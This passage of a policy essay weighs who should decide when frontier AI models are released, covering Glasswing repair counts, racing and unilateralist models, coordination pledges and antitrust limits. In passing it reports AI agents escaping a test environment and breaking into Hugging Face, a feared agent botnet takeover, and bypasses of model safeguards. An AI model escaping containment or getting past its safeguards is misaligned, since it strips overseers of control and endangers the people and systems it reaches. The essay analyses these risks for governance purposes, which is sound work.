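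This is a good objection to a rule that defenders must first repair every known flaw, but a weaker one to a rule about how quickly they can make repairs. Heron's developer and the hospitals could agree that the supplier must show in two drills that it can get an urgent repair installed in 90 per cent of the 300 hospitals within two weeks, and that the testing centre must have finished its work. The supplier could meet that standard while thousands of minor flaws remained, and it would not have to start over when the next model arrived. The 90 per cent figure is somewhat arbitrary, but so are many of the thresholds that developers set for their own models.

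The agreement should also have an end date, say six months, after which the release goes ahead unless someone with the authority to extend the wait gives reasons for doing so. Otherwise, institutions could delay a release by failing to prepare, and a rival of Heron's developer might encourage them to. Delay also hurts defenders, as OpenAI complained over GPT-5.6, and some institutions adapt only after they encounter a model in use.

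The adaptation buffer limits how long it is useful to wait. Once anyone can download a model as capable as Heron, keeping Heron from the public protects very few people. That may happen before the hospitals are ready.

### Who grades the test?

Most of what the public knows about Glasswing comes from Anthropic, which built the model, chose the partners, counted the repairs and earned money from the general release. In June, the day before Fable's launch, the well-known security expert Schneier (2026) pointed out something odd about the data in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He called it a big problem that the company withheld details and asked people to trust it.

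Anthropic has a good reason for some of the secrecy, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The usual practice is to disclose a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a repair comes out. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes cryptographic fingerprints of findings on its ledger. When it reveals the details of a finding, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to confirm that the company hasn't altered them. But this method can't expose findings that Anthropic never listed. In November the ledger had 7,349 entries, compared with almost 38,000 possible flaws.

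Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found discrepancies between the ledger and Anthropic's dashboard about five months into the project. The dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, but the ledger listed only 202. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws as serious, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, does not establish why the counts differ. One possible reason is that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice.

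If these are errors, they support opposite decisions. Overcounting repairs makes institutions look readier than they are, which favours an early release. Overstating severity makes the flaws look more dangerous, which favours a longer wait but also makes the model look more impressive to customers. A developer therefore doesn't always gain by exaggerating readiness, and Anthropic did publish the low repair figures that its critics quote. Outsiders can't tell which incentive was stronger in a given week.

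Most of this evidence could come from outside the developer. AISI and CAISI already measure how quickly open models catch up, hospitals know which fixes they have installed, and maintainers can say how many reports they can handle. The developer would still have to supply what only it knows, such as how many unreported flaws its model has found. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies might be the best place for this work in the medium term. In October, it announced that the Glasswing partners would move into one of three access tiers in a programme that Anthropic itself runs.

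## Should developers be trusted with the timing?

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, chose who could use it in the meantime, and then judged that a public version was safe enough. It may have made all three decisions well. Whether a company should have the power to make them is a separate question, and there are some good arguments that it should.

### What developers know

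A developer has trained the model, watched it fail and tried many ways of changing it. As Wang (2026) points out in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, the company that built a model therefore often knows more than any user about its training, how its abilities grow and the early signs of catastrophic risk, so it can act before a dangerous ability spreads. Amodei (2023) similarly told a US Senate committee that work at the frontier put Anthropic in a strong position "to see ahead and warn about risks".

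But the best person to give a warning may not be the right person to make the decision. Heron's tester knows that one attack in five gets past the filters, so whoever decides about the release should hear from her, whether they work for the developer or a government. The developer's knowledge therefore justifies a duty to report what it knows, but not a right to decide. Anthropic proposes roughly this duty in its framework for legislation, which would require the most capable developers to bring in external evaluators, disclose results and incidents on an ongoing basis, and answer to the government.

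A developer could object that reports leave things out. Much of what a team knows about a model is a feel for how it behaves, and an inexperienced official may misread test results. These are good reasons to put outside assessors in the same building as the team and to hire officials who have done such work.

Developers also know less than the argument assumes. Altman was surprised when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Knowing a model also gives a developer little information about the places where people will use it. Wang calls the resulting danger "authority without consequence", though he is writing about who should approve an AI system's actions inside a business and would still give developers strong authority over the release of frontier models. The phrase also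 fits Heron's release, because only the hospitals' supplier knows how long a repair takes, and the hospitals bear the consequences if the developer guesses wrong.

### Rules that go out of date

Amodei wrote in June that AI could turn from "an amusing toy" into a "full country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act, as Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. A rule can also be out of date on the day it takes effect. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it had more time to think, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics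 but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later advocated Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, recommended that companies develop AI risk management much as they develop products. They would adopt rough commitments early, notice what goes wrong and revise them. He warned that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and that research could take decades to mature. On this view, Anthropic's repeated changes to its thresholds are how the process should work.

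These arguments are strong against writing technical details into a statute but much weaker against giving someone outside the company the power to decide, because a legislature can create that power once and its holder can then use it quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the manufacturers applied. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves propose regulating the large developers rather than individual models, as American law does in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

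The drug regulator could move fast because it already had the staff and had told manufacturers which evidence it would want. The US government had neither advantage in June, when it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Ball and Ramakrishnan note the government's "dearth of technical expertise" in AI. For now, developers can fairly say that no outside body could make these decisions quickly and well. But that justifies letting them decide the timing only until such a body exists, and it would be a poor reason to oppose creating one.

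### Learning by exposure

OpenAI has long argued that institutions can't prepare for a model they have never encountered. *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that gradual releases, which the company calls iterative deployment, give people, policymakers and institutions time to see the benefits and downsides for themselves and to put regulation in place. *How we think about safety and alignment* says that if AI were going to arrive in one large jump, developers should treat each current system with outsized caution, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, it argues, developers should learn from the current system to make the next one safe.

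There is good evidence that using a model exposes problems that people hadn't seen beforehand. OpenAI's limited internal use revealed failures that its tests had missed, and Mythos Preview's reports showed how short of staff many open-source maintainers were. A hospital that has never seen an AI-assisted attack will probably not pay for a drill to prepare for one.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that this reasoning subtly tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

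A more basic problem is that learning from mistakes works only if people can recover from them. If the first mistake is the release of a new pathogen or a model's weights, institutions will understand the problem but be unable to fix it. OpenAI recognised this in its early statement, which described people working out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". The company has since placed GPT-6 Astra at the highest level of danger for cybersecurity in its own framework. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* goes further, saying that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them.

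Exposure also teaches little if it comes too fast. OpenAI's *Our principles* concedes that society and technology need time to adapt to each other. If Heron's hospitals need four months to adjust to a new model and the developer releases one every two months, two successors will be in use by the time the hospitals have adjusted to Heron. The hospitals could learn most of the same things, at much lower risk, from a restricted release to their supplier and ten similar firms. Iterative deployment is therefore a good argument for releasing in small steps, but it doesn't show that the developer should decide when to take each one.

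### Careless rivals

If a careful lab waits, a careless one may deploy first. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls the Race to the Top, responds to this worry. A successful, careful company is meant to draw the others towards its standards. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that leading also accelerates the field.

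thezvi replies that this runs two races at once, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can set an example without being in front. If so, Anthropic could accept a delay that put it in second place and keep some of its influence.

The worry about rivals is well founded. If the least careful lab sets the pace for everyone, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pledge to pause, that is a reason for a rule that binds every lab, though this is not the conclusion developers usually need. Amodei has reached it too. In the essay covered by Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), he warned that a single company breaking ranks could endanger everyone, however safely the others behaved. Altman argues that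 labs should start on their own without waiting for legislation, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

An American law would not bind Chinese labs, so this part of the argument holds. Amodei, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, says the best American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single two-month delay for all American labs would use up a sixth to a third of that lead. Repeating that delay before every release could use up all of it, unless the government also slowed China down. Amodei therefore combines his proposals with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centres and better protection against theft. It is uncertain whether those measures would work, but a lead of several months leaves room for some delay.

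### A gatekeeper with enemies

The hardest of these arguments to answer is that a government with power over releases could use it to reward friends and punish critics. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. He adds that rules only rich labs can afford to follow would protect those labs from newcomers.

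Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk in February 2026, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei called the move "retaliatory and punitive" in CBS News' *Full interview*. An official with the power to delay every release could apply the same pressure less visibly.

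Connections can matter even when nobody intends to punish anyone. Amazon reported the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it, according to Axios. A small security firm with the same evidence might not have reached anyone.

However, neither Hegseth nor the Commerce Department, in June, needed a law on frontier models to act. If release decisions are left to developers, officials who want to influence a release will still use powers that Congress created for other purposes, without published criteria, a deadline or a practical appeal. Amodei wants any government block to follow a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Such a process would at least give a judge a standard for reviewing the decision.

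That reply is incomplete, because a new power to block releases could add to the existing ones rather than replace them, and a president might appoint a loyal ally to use it. That risk is a reason to limit the gatekeeper's power, perhaps strictly, but it doesn't show that the same power would be safer with a company. Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness* reports that Altman counts "one lab ending up with too much power" among the main dangers of AI, and developers already choose who gets their strongest models first.

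### Who gains and who pays

Suppose Heron would earn its developer $10 million a day. The four months that the hospitals need would then cost the company about $1.2 billion. Suppose also that waiting would spare hospitals and patients $5 billion in harm. Society as a whole would be $3.8 billion better off with the wait, but a developer that cared only about money would wait only if it expected to pay for at least 24 per cent of that harm through lawsuits and lost business.

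Stronger liability would make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause. Amodei wants to preserve existing liability law alongside regulation, and thezvi agrees with him that liability alone is not enough. A victim may struggle to prove which model an attacker used, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

Executives do care about harm. Altman says he would be happy to tell OpenAI's investors that a decision was "extremely against your financial interest right now" but good for humanity, Mint reported. He may well mean it, but the people near Heron's hospitals would have to rely on him to recognise when such a decision was needed, and on his still being in charge.

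Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this case against Amodei while granting that he has a conscience and believes what he writes. Karpf argues that Amodei puts commercial ambition first. Amodei's worries led him to call for a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, and his proposals would require other companies to adopt practices that Anthropic already has. Karpf also doubts that evaluators who work inside a lab can remain independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that an evaluator earning $80,000 would work beside better-paid people with the same skills and eventually apply to join them. If the evaluators earned as much as the staff, their pay would come from funders deeply invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before its collapse,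 and notes that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it.

Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Amodei had called for the government to be able to block or reverse releases. On 30 November he added that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and that the government's power to block should extend to internal training and deployment. As the chief executive of a leading lab, Amodei would be the most obvious person for defenders of developer control to cite, but these statements contradict their position.

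But Karpf's suspicion fits Anthropic's lobbying better than it fits its chief executive's essays. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of the essay's proposals, says that Anthropic's lobbyists have supported exactly one federal bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. That October draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei describes to see whether Anthropic supports it.

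Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI would keep companies out of the decision. He told Axios that every sport separates the referee from the players, and that government should have the authority despite its present "capabilities". Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, doesn't want to give either side full control. She favours outside audits, legal liability and a technically capable agency that works closely with companies, which would remain responsible for avoiding unreasonable risks. She also warns that commercial pressure will rush anything that has to happen before a launch, including government approval, so she proposes assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps quarterly, whether or not a release is coming.

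Toner's point about rushing is a problem for Leahy's position as well as the companies', because a referee with three days to examine Heron will also feel pressure from the launch date. A quarterly assessment would cover the internal models behind the summer's incidents, but someone would still have to act on a bad result.

### Consent and proof

Even a developer with no conflict of interest would be risking the safety of other people, most of whom have never agreed to it. International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could* reports that Amodei is uneasy about private control of a technology that he says "belongs to all of us". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that society "must have a say" in how people use it.

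Most Americans polled want more caution about AI. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five would keep safety rules even if they slowed development, and that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. These figures measure opinion about the general pace of AI, so they can't settle whether Heron's developer should release next week. Hundreds of millions of people also show some approval of AI by using the products.

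People consent to individual medicines in a thin sense, through a legislature that set up a regulator and can change its rules. Developers have no comparable mandate to decide when to release a model. A public regulator in the US would only partly solve the problem, because patients in a Lisbon hospital don't vote for Congress, but at least some of the people at risk could remove officials who made bad decisions.

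Outsiders also have trouble checking whether developers deserve the trust they ask for. On 16 November OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on disputes, publication, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which presumably address some of Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope to be hired. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thinks such evaluators can check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. That would be a considerable improvement, although the evaluators are there by invitation and would have to leave when it ends.

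In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval might only give companies "a stamp of approval" for carrying on dangerously. If they are right, moving the decision outside the company achieves less than supporters hope. But the developer's own approval would be no more reliable, so this is little reason to leave the decision with the developer.

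### Waiting without permission

Many people who think a developer shouldn't release a model on its own authority would still let it hold one back without asking anyone. A needless delay is easier to correct than a premature release. If Heron's developer waits a month for no good reason, it can still release the model afterward, but it can't recover the stolen hospital records if it releases a month too early. A company also doesn't normally owe anyone a new product.

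Waiting can still seriously harm other people. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is even partly right, some people will die because a useful model arrived late, though nobody will be able to identify them.

A rough calculation shows how the choice depends on the chance of disaster. Suppose Heron's general release would prevent 30 more break-ins a month than it caused, apart from a probability p of a single disaster as bad as 3,000 break-ins. Waiting four months would remove the chance of disaster but result in 120 more break-ins (4 × 30). The wait would avoid harm equivalent to 3,000p break-ins on average, so it is worthwhile if p is above 4 per cent. If the developer believes p is 6 per cent and the true figure is 1 per cent, waiting does harm on balance, because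 it results in 120 more break-ins to avoid the equivalent of 30 on average.

A developer can therefore be wrong to wait. But the harm from waiting grows by 30 break-ins a month, and the developer can end the wait as soon as someone produces better evidence. A mistaken release could cause 3,000 break-ins at once. This supports letting developers wait a few months on their own authority. It gives much less support to a wait of several years, because by then the accumulated harm could be as bad as that from a mistaken release.

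The larger problem is that a developer that "waits" often goes on using the model. An opinion article in Observer argues for slowing deployment while development continues at full speed, and compares frontier labs to drug companies, which experiment freely but need approval before they sell. The comparison fails in one important way, because an unreleased model, unlike an unapproved drug, can be useful to its owner by writing the company's code and helping to build its successor. If Heron's developer withheld the model from the public for a year but kept using it, the company would gain a lead over its rivals while still running the risks of internal use, and the public would get none of the benefits.

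A restricted release creates a milder version of the same problem. When Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners, it also chose whose software would be repaired first. Its criteria were sensible, but a firm it left out had nowhere to appeal.

So a developer should be free to decide alone to delay deployment, but only for the stages it actually delays. It needs nobody's agreement to withhold Heron from customers and use it only for safety tests. But if it gives Heron to its researchers to speed up their work, it is deploying the model internally, and that decision needs the same justification as it would if a general release were planned for the next day.

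### When the safety team objects

Members of a safety team work for the company and often own shares in it, but their incentives differ somewhat from the chief executive's. Colleagues will blame them if the company releases a dangerous model, but won't credit them with the revenue from a successful launch. Some are also much more pessimistic about the technology. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, according to International Business Times. A tester with that view might oppose every release, so her objection is most useful when it concerns a problem specific to the model under review, such as a filter that fails one time in five.

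The weight an objection deserves depends on how freely the team can object. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5 per cent of planned releases would go badly. A team that speaks freely objects to most of those and to a few of the others. If managers pressure the team, it objects less often to both kinds of release.

| | Team speaks freely | Team under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to a release that would go badly | 80% of the time | 40% of the time |
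| Objects to a release that would go well | 10% of the time | 2% of the time |
| Chance of a bad release if the team objects | 30% | 51% |
| Chance of a bad release if it doesn't | 1.2% | 3.1% |

A team under pressure objects only when it is fairly sure, so its objections are more alarming. Its silence is less reassuring, because a release that nobody opposed is more than twice as likely to go badly as it would be without the pressure. An outsider who can't tell how much pressure a team is under should therefore take its objections seriously and be slow to rely on its approval.

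There is good reason to let a safety team delay a release even when the chief executive disagrees. The company is already free to wait, and the team would be using that freedom. The team's objection carries weight because it goes against its employer's interests and may lower the value of the team's own shares. Its approval deserves little more deference than the company's own judgement, because the company already wanted to release the model.

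Even a team that speaks freely has expertise only in the model. Heron's tester can report that one attack in five succeeds, but she knows no more than her chief executive about how quickly 300 hospitals can install a fix.

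## What happens when several labs each decide for themselves?

Even if Heron's developer makes every decision well, someone could still attack the hospitals with another company's model. Several labs tend to build models with similar abilities within months of each other, and each lab decides for itself when to release. If one of them misjudges the danger, the others' caution may achieve little. The labs also watch each other, so one lab's actions change how much the others stand to gain by waiting.

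### One mistake is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all care only about the common good, and in which any single member can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgement, the group will take the step more often than it should, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse. This happens because the member that acts is likely to be one that overestimated the benefits or underestimated the harm.

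Suppose five labs each have a model as capable as Heron, and any general release would be harmful. Each lab examines its own evidence and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the release acceptable. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent. With twelve labs, each with the same 10 per cent chance of error, it would be 72 per cent.

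If the labs decided by majority, at least three of the five would have to approve a bad release by mistake for it to go ahead. The chance of that is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9 per cent. If all five had to approve, the chance would be 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. But labs can also refuse a good release by mistake. If each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, requiring unanimity blocks 41 per cent of good releases, because one mistaken refusal is enough, while majority rule blocks only 0.9 per cent.

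These figures assume that the labs make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful. The labs use many of the same tests and hire from the same small group of people, so if one lab's tests miss a danger, the others' may too. The table shows the chance that a harmful release goes ahead if the five labs never share a judgement, if they do so half the time, and if they always do.

| Rule | Independent errors | Errors shared half the time | Errors always shared |
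|---|---|---|---|
| Any lab may release | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| Three of five must approve | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |

Shared errors make the curse milder, but they also remove most of the protection that a vote would give. A lab that shares its competitors' blind spots would learn more from an evaluator who tests differently than from four competitors who test the same way.

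A lab can partly correct for the curse on its own. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder allows for this and bids lower. Suppose five labs each test a model whose release is initially as likely to be good as harmful, and each lab is right nine times in ten. Each refusal then multiplies the odds of harm by nine, and each approval divides them by nine. If one lab approves and the other four refuse, the approving lab should put the odds that it is wrong at 9³, or 729 to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the curse does not affect every group of agents.

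But a lab can make this correction only if it knows that the others have refused. A competitor that hasn't released a model may have found a danger, or it may not have finished the model. It might also exaggerate a danger to gain time.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity that would discourage agents from acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, quotes their concession that the historical record doesn't clearly support such a principle. People who publish an unpopular discovery or expose wrongdoing also act without the group's consent, and others often benefit. The principle is more convincing when a lab publishes a model's weights, which commits everybody and can't be reversed, than when it hosts a model it can switch off.

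### Why a careful lab might hurry

The curse would affect even labs that had no interest in beating each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models labs that do want to win. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The team with the highest score for ability minus safety effort wins, and the more effort the winner put into safety, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

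If two teams know each other's abilities and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the leader can stay ahead only if its safety effort is no larger than its lead. Otherwise, the second team can overtake it by doing less safety work. If the teams mind losing only half as much, the leader can put twice as much effort into safety. Extra teams and greater hostility can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, information can too, because teams that know how close the race is have more reason to take risks.

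That model does not include time. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint marked as preliminary and not peer reviewed, adds it. The paper assumes two identical firms whose AI systems improve quickly at first and then more slowly. A better system is worth more to customers and does less harm, and a perfect one does none. The first firm to release takes a fixed share of the market, larger than half, and both firms prefer to earn money sooner.

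Suppose two firms plan to release on 1 October, and the first to release would take 70 per cent of the market. If one releases on 30 September instead, it raises its share from 50 to 70 per cent with a model that is hardly any worse. The other would then prefer to release on 29 September, and so on. The planned date keeps getting earlier until the model is so unfinished that a firm would earn just as much by letting its rival go first and releasing a much better model later.

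Qi proves that under these assumptions both firms release earlier than would be best for society. The gap grows with the advantage of being first and with the harm a bad model does. In the numerical example, the best date is 2.64 units of time after development begins, a firm without competitors would release at 2.40, and two competing firms release at 0.38. The formula for quality implies that the competing firms' models are then at about 32 per cent of their maximum quality, compared with 93 per cent at the best date. The units are arbitrary, so these figures don't show how many months too early a real release was.

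The preprint also compares remedies. A minimum quality standard brings the firms to the best date, while a tax equal to the harm moves them only to 0.78. If the firms promise to wait, and each can see and punish a breach, they can delay until 2.40 and gain nearly all the possible benefit. If nobody can check the promises, the firms ignore them.

In the example, requiring firms to wait between declaring a model finished and releasing it makes matters worse. Firms declare their models finished earlier to keep their place in the queue, and since they can't change a model under review, the public gets a worse one. Qi says this result depends on the ban on changes. If firms can keep improving their models during the wait, the delay helps.

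The main limit of this model is its assumption that more development makes a system safer. That fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but Heron is dangerous because it is good at finding flaws, and another six months of training might make it more dangerous to the hospitals. The risk to them falls as they install repairs, which takes time regardless of Heron's quality. If the harm in Qi's model worked this way, a compulsory wait could do some good even if the firms left their systems unchanged.

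Qi sees confirmation of the theory in November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models within about two weeks. The dates are consistent with the theory, but labs that buy similar chips and start similar projects at about the same time would probably finish together even without a race.

### Waiting if the other lab waits

Some labs might wait if they were sure their competitors would too. The payoffs below are invented and combine profit with how much each lab cares about the harm. The first number in each pair is the payoff for Heron's developer, and the second is the payoff for its rival.

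| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Heron's developer waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Heron's developer releases** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Heron's developer is sure that its rival will wait, it gets 4 by waiting and 3 by releasing, so it waits. If it expects the rival to release, it gets nothing by waiting and 2 by releasing, so it releases. When it isn't sure, let p be the chance that the rival waits. Waiting yields 4p on average and releasing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), so the developer should wait only if p is above two-thirds.

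The more rivals there are, the less likely it is that all of them will wait. If there are four, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of waiting, the chance that they all wait is 66 per cent. If a single release is enough to remove the benefit of waiting, Heron's developer should release, even though every lab would prefer that they all wait and the four rivals probably will.

Now suppose that releasing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the first lab takes most of the market. Each lab then does better by releasing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4 by holding back. Reassuring each lab that the other will hold back no longer helps. The labs would need a penalty of more than one point for releasing while the other holds back.

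It is unclear which of these situations the real labs are in. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, which fits the first situation. But a lab in the second situation could make the same offer, since it wouldn't have to act until others accepted. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told reporters that restraint by one company alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Qi. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written competitors' behaviour into their safety frameworks, which suggests they don't expect to be able to rely on each other.

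### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from frontier lab staff. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. The signatories said that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world lacked the tools to control the pace deliberately. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. Some of the signatories run the labs that create this pressure, but they didn't think they could solve the problem alone.

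In early September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In the second step, the companies would agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He added that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.

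Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing, as he defined it, would leave time for this work without halting training. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

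Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied within hours. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Musk posted that Amodei was right. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the three as endorsing variations of the proposal. They did not publicly agree on a particular limit or date. Mark Zuckerberg rejected a general slowdown, so Meta could have gained from any delay the other four agreed on.

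The White House did not give Amodei the support he had asked for. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Chinese state media dismissed the proposal as a response to Chinese competition, and China Daily called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". That description is fair for the second step, because Amodei also wanted to slow China's progress and preserve America's lead. China would have little reason to join later on terms set by its rivals.

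An agreement without China could still reduce the risk. Suppose five American labs decide by majority vote, while a Chinese lab with an equally capable model and the same 10 per cent error rate decides alone. The chance of a harmful release falls from 47 per cent, with all six labs deciding separately, to about 11 per cent. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the Chinese lab.

### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

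On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delays, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Developers could raise these limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. They also wanted to require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

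The second idea resembles Qi's minimum standard, because a lab that rushed would gain nothing until it could show that its safeguards worked. OpenAI said that it currently makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. In a passage of the statement quoted by Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI argued that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. Not knowing what standards other labs follow is the uncertainty about p in the payoff table, and a standard that everyone could check would reduce it.

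OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is roughly as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. The company called perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and promised to publish its own progress. To pass the first threshold, a lab would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as models improve.

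Perplexity has serious weaknesses for this purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that it is hard to compare between labs and misses much of what models gain by reasoning at length before answering, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). OpenAI measured it on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. A lab could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable in other ways. Publishing the figures could also have the effect that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman warned about if a lab sees how close its competitors are and decides to hurry.

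The same report noted that OpenAI's proposal had fewer details than Amodei's and gave the government no role. The proposal didn't explain who would make a lab comply. It said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make that commitment.

### Why an agreement might be illegal

Any joint schedule faces a legal problem in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against their harms. But they condemn a few types without considering the reasons for them, and an agreement to limit output is a classic example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause would look much like an agreement to limit output,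 because each lab would be promising its rivals to hold back new models.

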